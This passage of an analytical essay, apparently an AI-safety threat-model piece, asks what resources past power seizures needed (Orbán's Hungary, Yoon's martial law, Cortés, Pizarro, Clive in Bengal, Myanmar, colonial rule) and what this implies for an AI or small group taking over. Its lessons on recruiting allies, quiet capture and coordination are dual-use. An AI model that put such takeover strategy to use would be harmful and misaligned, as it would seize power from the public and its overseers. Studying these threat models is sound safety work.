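Orbán's most important laws were about who held office and for how long. He added judges to the constitutional court, though capturing it still took him three years. He lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges, and since the oldest judges tended to run the courts, this opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies at once. He replaced opposition figures and neutral experts in other public bodies and gave their successors longer terms, so that they would outlast a normal government. The chief prosecutor and the members of the council that regulates the media had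 nine-year terms. New rules of procedure stopped opposition members from speaking on the floor of parliament.

Critics had trouble objecting because each law looked reasonable on its own. When Orbán enlarged the constitutional court, he also let individuals bring complaints to it, which was a legitimate reason to add judges. Scheppele points out that the United States tolerates gerrymandered districts and that Germany lets districts differ from the average size by up to 15%. Each country has other rules that limit the damage, but a government that copies both practices without those rules can steal an election.

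The election law of 2011 also gave winners a bonus. Suppose a candidate wins a district by 25,000 votes to 18,000. She needed only 18,001 to win, so her party adds the other 6,999 to the national total used to calculate its share of the remaining seats. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again, this time with only 45% of the vote.

Scheppele writes that a country under such a leader "looks perfectly normal" to a casual visitor. This is the best historical support for the idea that someone can take control of a state quietly. But lawyers and journalists who opposed Orbán documented most of these changes as they happened. They no longer held any office with the power to stop him.

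### The election of April 2026

In 2018 Scheppele thought Poland had a better chance of recovering than Hungary, where Fidesz dominated the media and the democratic opposition had achieved nothing. She warned that once such leaders had destroyed the constitutional system, voters would find it impossible to remove them, though she allowed that some of these countries might become democratic again.

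Hungarians voted Orbán out on 12 April 2026, and he conceded that night. The winner, Péter Magyar, had left Fidesz's circle only two years earlier, and his party, Tisza, had never run in a national parliamentary election. According to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), turnout reached a record 79.56%, and Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats.

The election had not been fair. OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), a statement by international observers, reports extensive misuse of public office and resources by the ruling party, but also that candidates could campaign freely. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) describes confidence in the register of voters inside Hungary and serious concerns about the register for postal votes, which groups aligned with Fidesz helped to collect. The government had tilted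 nearly everything before the count in its own favor, but it had not made up the result, which would have required thousands of polling officials to lie.

Orbán's own election law then worked against him. A strictly proportional system would have given Tisza about 106 seats, a majority but well short of the 133 needed to change the constitution. Magyar would have governed alongside a president, prosecutors and judges chosen by Fidesz, some with years left to serve. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) calls the actual result a mirror image of the 2022 election, when Fidesz won 67.8% of the seats with 54% of the vote.

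Magyar's 141 seats allowed him to move fast. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 to amend the constitution and remove President Tamás Sulyok, with Fidesz boycotting the vote, according to an AFP caption in Šaravanja (2026), *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*. Sulyok resisted at first but then signed the amendment that ended his term, as Pester Lloyd's *Sulyok unterzeichnet seine eigene Absetzung* (2026) reports. The chief prosecutor resigned the same month, citing political pressure, according to Özen (2026), *Magyar'dan ilk adım*. By November Hungary had a new chief prosecutor, whom Euronews' *Hungary appoints new prosecutor for anti-graft drive after Orbán fall* (2026) describes as the head of a campaign against corruption.

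Sixteen years of legal capture did not give Orbán decisive influence, since his opponents could still reverse it. This fits Bermeo's 2016 argument that the newer forms of backsliding are easier to reverse than the old ones. The political scientist Javier Corrales, who first used the phrase "autocratic legalism", likewise argues in an interview, ECPS's *Prof. Corrales*, that heavily manipulated elections can remain competitive. But Hungary is one case, and Scheppele's other examples include Russia and Venezuela, where the pretense of democracy disappeared after a little more than a decade. Orbán also never tested whether the police would keep him in office after a defeat.

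Magyar is removing Orbán's appointees with the same tool that Orbán used to install them, and the winner of a single election could use it to capture the state again. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reports criticism that the rushed election of a new constitutional judge resembled Orbán's methods. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers it dangerous but necessary to remove Sulyok and the constitutional court's head, Péter Polt. Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, finds that the changes have broad public support, though some analysts expect a backlash.

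### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried the fast method. He commanded the armed forces, his ministers ran the police, and the constitution allowed him to declare martial law in an emergency. He declared it on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and a military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's.

Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building, but lawmakers got in, some by climbing the fence. Citizens crowded around the soldiers, and the lawmakers' staff blocked doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to end martial law if a majority of all 300 members demand it. At about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would comply, and his cabinet lifted the decree.

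The vote needed 151 members, so it would have failed if Yoon's forces had kept out 40 more, which they had the means to do. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. Soldiers broke windows and entered the building, but they never went into the chamber. A colonel in the capital's defense command testified that he had told reinforcements to stop before they crossed a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Most of the police and soldiers turned up and stood where their officers put them, but they moved slowly and neither mutinied nor did what Yoon wanted.

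All eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon in April 2025. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their duties. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the court found that the decree had no legal grounds and that Yoon had not followed the required procedures.

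The criminal courts went further, and in July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for violating his ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation, and using the presidential security service to resist his arrest. He had told ministers of his decision instead of asking for their views, and nine ministers either got no call or heard too late. He has also been sentenced to life for rebellion and was appealing that sentence in July. Such sentences may also make officers more reluctant to join another attempt.

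Yoon's failure does not cleanly test whether legal offices are enough without obedience, because he also lacked one of the positions he needed. His opponents controlled the Assembly, which had the legal power to overrule him. Hitler was also short of votes in parliament, but his police had more than three weeks between the Fire Decree and the Enabling Act to arrest members, and had already been under Göring's command for a month when the decree was issued. Yoon had two and a half hours and relied on men who had sworn to defend a democratic constitution. Yet his own guards did obey him, and kept investigators from arresting him for weeks after he had lost his powers.

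### Orders and obedience

An office gives its holder the right to issue orders and makes them look normal. Most officials will do what their minister tells them without asking who benefits, and anyone who refuses has to justify it and may lose their job. The holder also gets the state's staff, files and payroll on the first day, which is how Göring came to command 50,000 policemen without recruiting any of them.

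But an order usually passes through several people before it is carried out. Suppose it goes from a president to a minister, a general, a colonel, a captain and a squad, and each of the five recipients has a 90% chance of carrying it out. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 70% each, it is only 17%. People watch each other, as the officers in coups do, so their choices tend to match and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, moderate reluctance at each step can stop an order even if nobody openly refuses it.

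Yoon needed soldiers to use force against elected politicians on live television, while Orbán needed clerks to process a judge's retirement, which hardly anyone would refuse to do. Slow capture is therefore much less likely to meet resistance at any one step, but it takes years, and in Hungary it left Orbán at risk of losing an election every four years.

For an AI system or a small group, the claim that institutional positions require few resources is therefore rather misleading. Holding them takes little, but getting them took 11.7 million votes and a paramilitary army in Germany, a party of more than a million members in Czechoslovakia, and 2.7 million votes in Hungary. Someone who secretly directed a minister could give the minister's orders without first winning office, but would be obeyed only as much as the minister was, and Papen and Schleicher were obeyed too little. The automated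 army that Davidson and colleagues describe would change this more than any extra office could, because it would have no colonel who could stop the reinforcements at the bridge.

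## What resources did conquests by small forces require?

Foreign conquerors start without the army rank that coup plotters have, or the voters and party that elected leaders have. If a few hundred of them have taken over empires, an AI system with no rank or office might be able to do something similar.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes this argument from three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire of several million people in little more than two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and captured its emperor the same year. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control the richest sea trade in the world.

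Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with a minuscule share of the world's resources. He thinks the conquerors had better technology and strategy than their opponents, but not vastly better. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Cortés, whose expedition was illegal, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues against the view that an AI starting in a laboratory with little money would need godlike abilities to take over.

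Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the conquests. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar societies. In a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he checked his guesses against a history book and found that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. He ranks horses as the most important Spanish technology, ahead of armor, steel weapons and guns, and adds that the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around the Aztec capital may have been necessary for victory. The Aztecs had no horses, steel or cannon, so the Spaniards' technological lead in Mexico was probably larger than Kokotajlo's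 summary suggests.

### Who did the fighting in Mexico

If the Aztec empire had five million people, they outnumbered Cortés's 500 men 10,000 to one. But on his way to the capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the Tlaxcalans contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of how local armies fought, food, and a safe place to retreat to.

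Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and took the emperor, Montezuma, hostage. The next year he went back to the coast and surprised a Spanish force, about twice the size of his own, that had come to arrest him. He took the survivors into his army, so someone else had paid to send many of his Spanish soldiers. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards and their allies fought their way out at night and lost hundreds of men.

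The historian Fernando Cervantes, in Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders*, says that the Aztecs could have finished the Spaniards off that night. The Spanish survivors were hardly directing their more numerous allies when they reached Tlaxcala. They were wounded and hungry, and Tlaxcala's rulers demanded better terms for the alliance before they would feed them, according to Navarrete (2021), in *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*.

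By the final assault, which began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the attacking army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that the two armies were of the same order of magnitude.

The allies behaved much like undecided officers in a coup. In late June, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home, according to the historian Matthew Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). They came back in July, when the defenders were retreating and the city looked likely to fall.

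In his talk, Kokotajlo treats conquest as a kind of diplomacy. The conqueror has to persuade people to obey him, partly by becoming the ruler whom everyone expects everyone else to accept. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so he doesn't have to defeat all his enemies at once, and his own advantage only has to be big enough to win the early fights. A force of 500 can grow quickly this way, reaching 100,000 in fewer than eight doublings.

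The conquest of Mexico suggests that a group taking over a civilization can supply a very small part of the force itself. It is also evidence that the group still needs a large force overall, because the Aztecs fell to an army of roughly the size one would expect.

But this second idea matters only if the small part ends up in charge. The allies had their own reasons for fighting, and the Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy an old enemy. Carballo explains that states in the region usually taxed the cities they defeated and left their politics and religion alone, so the allies did not expect the direct rule that Spain was starting to impose. They still gained something, and for the rest of the century the Tlaxcalans argued for partial autonomy as a recognized "Indian Republic" under Spain.

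The Spaniards also took a long time to gain control. According to Restall, the thousand Spaniards present when Tenochtitlan fell were very far from controlling Mexico. Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, formerly one of the empire's three ruling cities, were best placed to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years, and the Spaniards' allies outnumbered them in these too. Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed.

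In the discussion under *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo answers this kind of objection by dating conquest to what amounts to the point of no return. He counts a society as conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if they need another century to govern it.

It is hard to say when Mexico passed that point. It hadn't by 1519, because the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in 1520. In August 1521, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco together could probably still have overwhelmed a thousand Spaniards. They had no strong reason to, and more Spaniards kept arriving. The allies seem to have lost their chance gradually, over years when they still had far more soldiers than the Spaniards who were coming to rule them. This is the most troubling part of the story for anyone worried about AI, and it is true whether or not Cortés conquered Mexico with 500 men.

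### Disease and civil war

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés. It killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population that autumn, including Montezuma's successor. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro's invasion, and two of his sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war over the throne.

Atahualpa had just defeated his brother Huáscar in a civil war when Pizarro arrived and asked for a peaceful meeting. Pizarro ambushed him there, killed his mostly unarmed attendants, and held him hostage for months, while the Incas obeyed orders given in his name. After executing him in 1533, the Spaniards marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from Huáscar's side. They then ruled through Manco Inca, another brother. Manco rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but fewer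 than 200 Spaniards and their local allies held Cuzco against him. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572, forty years after the ambush.

Critics of Kokotajlo's post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, said that disease, more than skill or technology, had destroyed these empires. In response, he limited the lesson to times of "chaos & disruption" in a note added to the version on the website of AI Impacts, a research group. He withdrew that note in a second one after reading three long history books.

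He correctly points out that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard during the siege. His argument that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived is weaker. It leads him to put the chance that Cortés would have won without smallpox at above 10% and possibly above 50%, but it relies on the traditional story of Montezuma's surrender, which Restall disputes. In Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), Restall says that many supposed facts about Cortés and Montezuma's meeting turned out to be inventions. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, Carballo similarly describes the familiar account as Spanish men glorifying themselves. If Cortés was closer to a guest with a hostage than to a ruler, his months in the palace are weak evidence that he could have kept Mexico.

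Kokotajlo also replies that the numbers were so lopsided that disease couldn't have mattered much. Even if epidemics had made the Aztec empire 90% smaller from the start, it would still have had 500,000 people, or a thousand for each of Cortés's original men. But an epidemic also kills commanders and heirs, and the survivors may then fight over who is in charge, as they did in Peru. A population cut to a tenth but still with its leaders would be much harder to conquer than a full-sized one at war with itself. Kokotajlo accepts that disease helped mainly by causing disorder, and adds that disorder is common in history anyway. That is fair, but it means a taker may have to wait for a crisis or cause one.

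His main reply is that neither plague nor civil war explains the conquests of Albuquerque, whose opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did. Albuquerque also relied on other people's soldiers. When he attacked Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, in 1511, several hundred of his about 1,400 men came from India's Malabar coast. He also had the support of a king, who supplied the ships.

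Albuquerque's aims were more modest, though. He wanted ports, and he didn't get all of them. An attack on Calicut failed badly in 1510, and he failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never closed the old trade route through the Red Sea. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that early European expansion is best explained by local allies and, above all, by Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states. A New York Journal of Books review of his book *Empires of the Weak* quotes him as writing that Europeans knew they had little chance against the great Asian empires. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's case, but his is the one case in which the conqueror did not take over a large society. To answer the objection fully, Kokotajlo needs a case in which a small force took over a large society without an epidemic.

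### The East India Company in Bengal

Bengal is such a case. It was one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal empire, with more than 20 million people, and its governor, the nawab, ruled almost independently. The East India Company, a private British trading company, had posts there. In June 1757 the company's commander, Robert Clive, met the nawab's army at Plassey with about 3,000 men, roughly 2,100 of them Indian. The nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, had around 50,000.

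Clive had already made a bargain with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders, with the help of Bengali bankers who also wanted the nawab gone. Mir Jafar would become nawab and, in return, pay the Company and its friends. During the battle, Mir Jafar and other commanders in the plot kept most of the nawab's army out of the fighting. The Company lost about two dozen dead. The payments came to about £2.5 million, and Clive received about £234,000.

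The East India Company's victory at Plassey was closer to a coup than a conquest. Its force was about 6% of the size of the army it faced, and it won because most of that army did not fight. The Company paid nothing for this in advance, because the new nawab covered the cost from Bengal's treasury. A group seeking power may need little money of its own if it can promise captured resources to its allies and those allies believe it will win.

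The victory did not yet give the Company decisive influence. Mir Qasim, a later nawab whom the Company had put on the throne, turned against it and allied with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighboring Awadh. In October 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops, most of them Indian, beat an army several times larger. Unlike the earlier victory, this one had not been arranged in advance, and the Company had more than 800 killed and wounded.

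In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring regions. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year after costs. The Company spent much of the money on Indian soldiers, and its armies in India grew from roughly 3,000 men around 1750 to more than 150,000 by 1805. Bengal's taxpayers thus paid for the army that controlled them and for many of the Company's later conquests.

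Bengal is better evidence than Mexico that a takeover can require few resources. The East India Company didn't need an epidemic, only a few thousand soldiers, a bargain with one well-placed man, and then a tax system that already worked. But it had traded in Bengal for more than a century, it had credit and forts, and a British naval squadron and a regiment of the regular army had joined Clive's campaign. Even with a friendly nawab in power, the Company took eight years and a second war to secure control of the revenue.

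### Small expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considers and rejects the idea that he picked his cases to fit his conclusion. He thinks it can't be a coincidence that three conquerors came from the same small corner of Europe within a few decades of each other. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so Spaniards hadn't tried and failed to take a long list of similar empires. When asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar.

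Those parties deserve more attention, because many of them were as large as the successful ones.

| Expedition | Own force | Local help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500, later 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 warriors | Aztec capital fell |
| Pizarro in Peru, 1532–33 | 168 at first | One side of a civil war | Captured the emperor and Cuzco |
| Narváez in Florida, 1527–28 | About 500 at departure | Almost none | Four known survivors of the march inland |
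| De Soto in Florida and beyond, 1539–43 | About 600 | Little that lasted | De Soto and about half his men died |
| Clive in Bengal, 1757 | About 3,000 | Most of the enemy army stood aside | Ally became nawab |
| Walker in Nicaragua, 1855–57 | About 60 at first | One side of a civil war | Became president, then driven out |
| Bay of Pigs, Cuba, 1961 | About 1,400 | No uprising | Defeated in three days |

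CNM's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*, a college history text, describes how Pánfilo de Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés, set out from Spain with about 500 people to explore Florida, was shipwrecked, and lost nearly everyone. Hernando de Soto is an even better test of Kokotajlo's explanation because he had gained the right experience under Pizarro. American Heritage recounts that he brought home enough booty to be one of the richest men in Spain. He took hostages in North America as Pizarro had in Peru, but each chief ruled only a small area, so no one he could capture had authority over half a continent.

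So the successful conquerors needed a state they could take over. The Aztecs and the Incas had capitals, tribute systems and many resentful subjects, and Bengal had a treasury and tax collectors. In this respect a modern state resembles Peru more than Florida. But centralization did not make a state easy to conquer. The Chinese navy beat Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. In North Africa, according to Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak*, the Portuguese and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and sums of money for very little gain.

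The failures matter because an expedition can be likely to survive each stage of its growth and still be unlikely to survive them all. Suppose a force of 500 has to double its strength eight times to pass 100,000, and has an 80% chance of surviving each stage. Its chance of surviving all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. About five out of six such expeditions would fail, most of them before doing anything that later generations would remember.

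William Walker, an American adventurer, nearly conquered Nicaragua. Invited by one side in a civil war, he landed in 1855 with about 60 men, captured the other side's capital within months, and made himself president the next year. The neighboring countries then united against him, and he had surrendered by May 1857. A Honduran firing squad shot him in 1860. Cortés's opponents never formed an alliance as broad as the one that beat Walker.

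The planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion partly modeled it on the CIA's operation in Guatemala, where the regular army had turned against the president. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles, at a cost of about $46 million, up from an initial budget of $4.4 million. Fidel Castro had replaced the old army with his own and built a militia of around 200,000. His police detained tens of thousands of suspected opponents, and no uprising came. More than 100 of the invaders died, and Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200. The plan needed the support of Cuban officers and citizens, which more air cover would not have supplied, though it might have let the exiles hold the beach for longer. Defenders of the plan instead blame President Kennedy, who canceled a second air strike on Castro's planes.

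The CIA lost in Cuba even though it had three times as many men there as in Guatemala and spent at least twice as much. In these cases, the size of the attacker's own force predicts the result poorly. It helps much more to know whether local people with soldiers or authority had reason to join the attacker or stand aside.

### The death toll

The conquests in the Americas are poor precedents for an unnoticed takeover because so many people died. Estimates of the deaths in the siege of Tenochtitlan alone commonly exceed 100,000. Central Mexico's population before 1519 is very uncertain, but most estimates imply that it fell by about 80% or more over the next century, mainly because of epidemics but also because of war and forced labor. Peru also lost much of its population.

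Conquerors couldn't have kept their violence secret. Cortés gained allies through battles and massacres that people heard about, because warriors deciding whether to join him had to know who was winning. An AI that gathered support in the same way would have to let people see its victories.

Bengal changed hands more quietly. The Battle of Plassey killed perhaps 500 people, and afterwards Mir Jafar sat on the throne and the same officials collected the same taxes. Merchants and rulers across India knew that the Company had made a nawab, but no one could have inferred this from the number of deaths that year. The rains failed in 1769, five years after Buxar, the last battle in which Bengal's rulers had a serious chance of driving the Company out. The Company kept demanding its land tax through the famine that followed, which killed an estimated one million to ten million people.

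## Does holding power cost more than seizing it?

The soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon held power for about two days. They arrested him on the night of 17 February 1964. Over the radio, they asked the public to stay calm and promised that Gabon would remain friendly to France. They made his main rival, Jean-Hilaire Aubame, head of a provisional government. France sent several hundred troops anyway, who had put M'Ba back in office by the night of 19 February. About twenty people died. M'Ba then ruled until his death in 1967.

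The plotters had enough men to arrest President M'Ba but not enough to keep out French paratroopers. M'Ba couldn't have kept the office on his own either, and he regained it only because France sent troops.

### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's army took power in a morning, on 1 February 2021. Soldiers detained the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and other politicians before dawn, and within hours the army announced a state of emergency on its television channel. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, led the coup himself, so he didn't have to win over hesitating units.

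Huge crowds protested against the army's takeover, and many thousands of doctors, teachers, railway workers and other state employees stopped work. The security forces put down the protests violently, which set off an armed resistance and then a civil war (ABC News, *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition*, 2026). The army's opponents include the People's Defense Force, which fights for a rival government, and ethnic armies that have wanted more autonomy for decades.

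By June 2026, Myanmar's army had retaken only 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, according to ISP-Myanmar's *MAF’s Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026). It had regained about 9% of the lost area. ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces’ Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) puts 39% of the country outside the army's control in May. That figure covers only land connected with one offensive, which ethnic armies began in October 2023, so the full share may be higher.

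The army has had the advantage recently. ACLED, an organization that tracks conflicts, counts about 27 recaptured towns in its *Myanmar outlook* (2026) but expects a long war of attrition without a decisive victory. In November the army said it had captured 11 bases in six days in the south. But a three-month offensive in the western state of Rakhine had made little progress by 4 December, according to Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026).

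ACLED, which tallies deaths from media reports, had counted 100,114 people killed on all sides of Myanmar's war by July 2026, according to AFP's *Estimated 100,000 killed in Myanmar post-coup conflict* (2026). No official toll exists, and estimates vary widely. The United Nations estimates that more than 3.7 million people are displaced within the country, according to The Star's *Five years on, over 100,000 dead* (2026). In a population of about 54 million, these figures amount to roughly one person in 540 killed and one in 15 displaced.

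Myanmar's output shrank by 2% in the fiscal year 2025/26, and the World Bank's *Myanmar’s economy shows tentative stabilization but fuel shock intensifies pressures* (2026) projects 2% growth for the following year. The World Bank (2025) had forecast that output in 2025/26 would be 13% below its pre-pandemic level. The war is only part of the reason, as the Bank expected the March 2025 earthquake alone to reduce a year's output by about 4%.

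Nearly six years after the coup, Myanmar's generals still run the capital and the largest cities, and Min Aung Hlaing is now president. But they don't have decisive influence over the whole country, because armed opponents still reverse their decisions across much of it.

### What a ruler needs from other people

Myanmar's generals have jets, artillery and prisons, but they still need many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to fight, or at least not desert. Officials have to keep records, run the power grid and pay the soldiers. Taxpayers have to hand over money, or at least produce something the state can seize. Informers have to tell the police who is organizing, or the police must guess whom to punish. Davidson and colleagues write that even dictators rely on others, which spreads power through a society.

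Fear makes cooperation cheaper, but only while few people refuse. Suppose the police can punish 1,000 people a month. If 1,000 people stop paying taxes, each of them can expect punishment, but if 100,000 stop, each faces a risk of only 1%. Let *K* be the number of people the police can punish, *N* the number who refuse, and *L* the loss that punishment causes. Someone who refuses then expects to lose *LK*/*N*. If refusing is worth *r* to that person, it pays when

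*N* > *LK* / *r*.

With *L* = 50, *r* = 5 and *K* = 1,000, the threshold is 10,000 people. If fewer people refuse, they regret it, resistance shrinks, and the ruler soon has hardly anyone to punish. If more refuse, each person who joins makes refusing safer. This is the same coordination game as in a coup, but it has far more players and goes on for as long as the ruler is in office. The same police force might therefore be large enough for decades and then suddenly be far too small.

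### How many soldiers an occupation takes

Military planners have tried to estimate the force needed to keep order among people who may not cooperate. Quinlivan (1995) argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* that the force required depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force protects and controls civilians. He compared soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in different places. The last column applies each ratio to a country of 50 million people.

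| Place | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Same ratio for 50 million people |
|---|---|---|
| United States, everyday policing | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| American zone of Germany after the Second World War | 2.2 | 110,000 |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 | 285,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 330,000 |
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Northern Ireland, from about 1969 | About 20 | 1,000,000 |

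The ratio of 20 per 1,000 residents later became a rule of thumb, and the US Army and Marine Corps gave it as a minimum in their 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies. For a country of 50 million, that means a million people in uniform. A foreign occupier needs even more, because its soldiers have to go home. Quinlivan calculated that if troops serve six months and then spend a year at home, only a third of them can be deployed at any time. On that schedule, keeping a million in place takes three million.

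Quinlivan called his cases suggestive, not definitive. McGrath, in a study for the US Army, traced the figure of 20 troops per 1,000 people to some questionable assumptions. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, tested the figure on 41 conflicts and estimated that the government side has a 50% chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75% chance with 40. On a curve through those two points, 20 troops give a chance of only about 55%. They counted a stalemate as a success and divided by the population of the area where the fighting took place. Researchers who made other choices didn't find the same relationship. Three of the governments in the 41 conflicts lost despite having more than 50 troops per 1,000 people.

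Iraq after 2003 is the best-known case of an occupier with too few soldiers. A month before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that the operation would need "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers," according to The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006). The United States had about 150,000 in the country when Baghdad fell, according to Downsizing Government's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces*. Iraq had about 25 million people, so the rule of thumb of 20 soldiers per 1,000 people implied a force of 500,000. That October, StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) put the foreign force at 6 per 1,000 and described most of the country as at peace, but that peace did not last.

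The US-led invasion force took Baghdad in three weeks. About 140 American soldiers died before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003, and more than 4,300 died over the next eight years. In May 2003 the occupiers dissolved the Iraqi army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party from state jobs. This deprived them of several hundred thousand people who might have helped them, and left many armed men without an income.

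By the peak of the American troop surge in 2007, the force had reached 20 per 1,000, but only if one includes Iraqi forces, as Kneece and colleagues do. The United States was also starting to pay local men, many of them former insurgents, to guard their neighborhoods. This program eventually had around 100,000 members, who earned about $300 a month. At that rate, their wages came to $360 million a year, while the war cost the United States well over $100 billion a year. Violence fell sharply, and people still argue about how much of this was due to the extra troops and how much to former enemies changing sides.

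### Empires with few staff

European empires ruled far more people with far fewer staff of their own. In *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, Richens (2009) used official staff lists and population records to examine the number of administrators in 33 African colonies. In the late 1930s, barely 3,000 Europeans administered almost 90 million people in the British, French and Belgian colonies, or about one for every 30,000.

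British India was similar. In his essay *The colonial core of the steel frame*, Tharoor (2016), an Indian politician and critic of the empire, counts 31,000 Britons there in 1805, including 22,000 soldiers and 2,000 civil officials. By 1931 there were 168,000, including 60,000 soldiers and police and 4,000 civil officials, in a country of nearly 300 million. That is 0.2 British soldiers or police per 1,000 people, a hundredth of the planners' ratio. A 24-year-old district officer might be in charge of a million people.

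These figures leave out local forces, which the planners' ratio includes. Most soldiers and nearly all policemen in British India were Indian. Even in Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time security personnel were police and special constables, many of them local men. The ratios measure how many people are needed to keep order, and a ruler can often recruit most of them locally.

In Africa the colonial powers used local authority mainly through indirect rule. They left existing chiefs and customary courts in place and governed through them. A chief could collect taxes or settle a quarrel over land, and people obeyed him partly because they already accepted his authority. Where there was no chief, colonial officials appointed one, but he had to be someone the community would tolerate. According to a 1935 report from Sierra Leone, officers were to study a people's history and look for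 a system those people would "accept and obey now."

Indirect rule also turned conflict away from the colonizers, because people fought each other over who should be chief and what custom required. An official in what is now Ghana wrote in 1930 that disturbances there were invariably "faction fights."

However, a government that ruled through tradition also had to respect it. Richens describes how colonial officials tried to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land but largely failed, because chiefs and their subjects could appeal to custom against them. This kind of rule needed few resources partly because it changed little. A ruler who only wants revenue, order and no rivals can leave most of a society alone, but changing how people live takes a much larger staff.

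Colonial rule that relied on local cooperation was fragile. In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers in northern India mutinied, and Britain had to send tens of thousands of troops and fight for more than a year to regain control. Afterwards it kept about one British soldier for every two Indian ones, an expensive precaution against another mutiny. India became independent in 1947, and most of Africa followed within twenty years. By then the colonial powers could no longer count on enough local cooperation, and they were unwilling to pay for the forces needed to replace it.

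### Who pays for it

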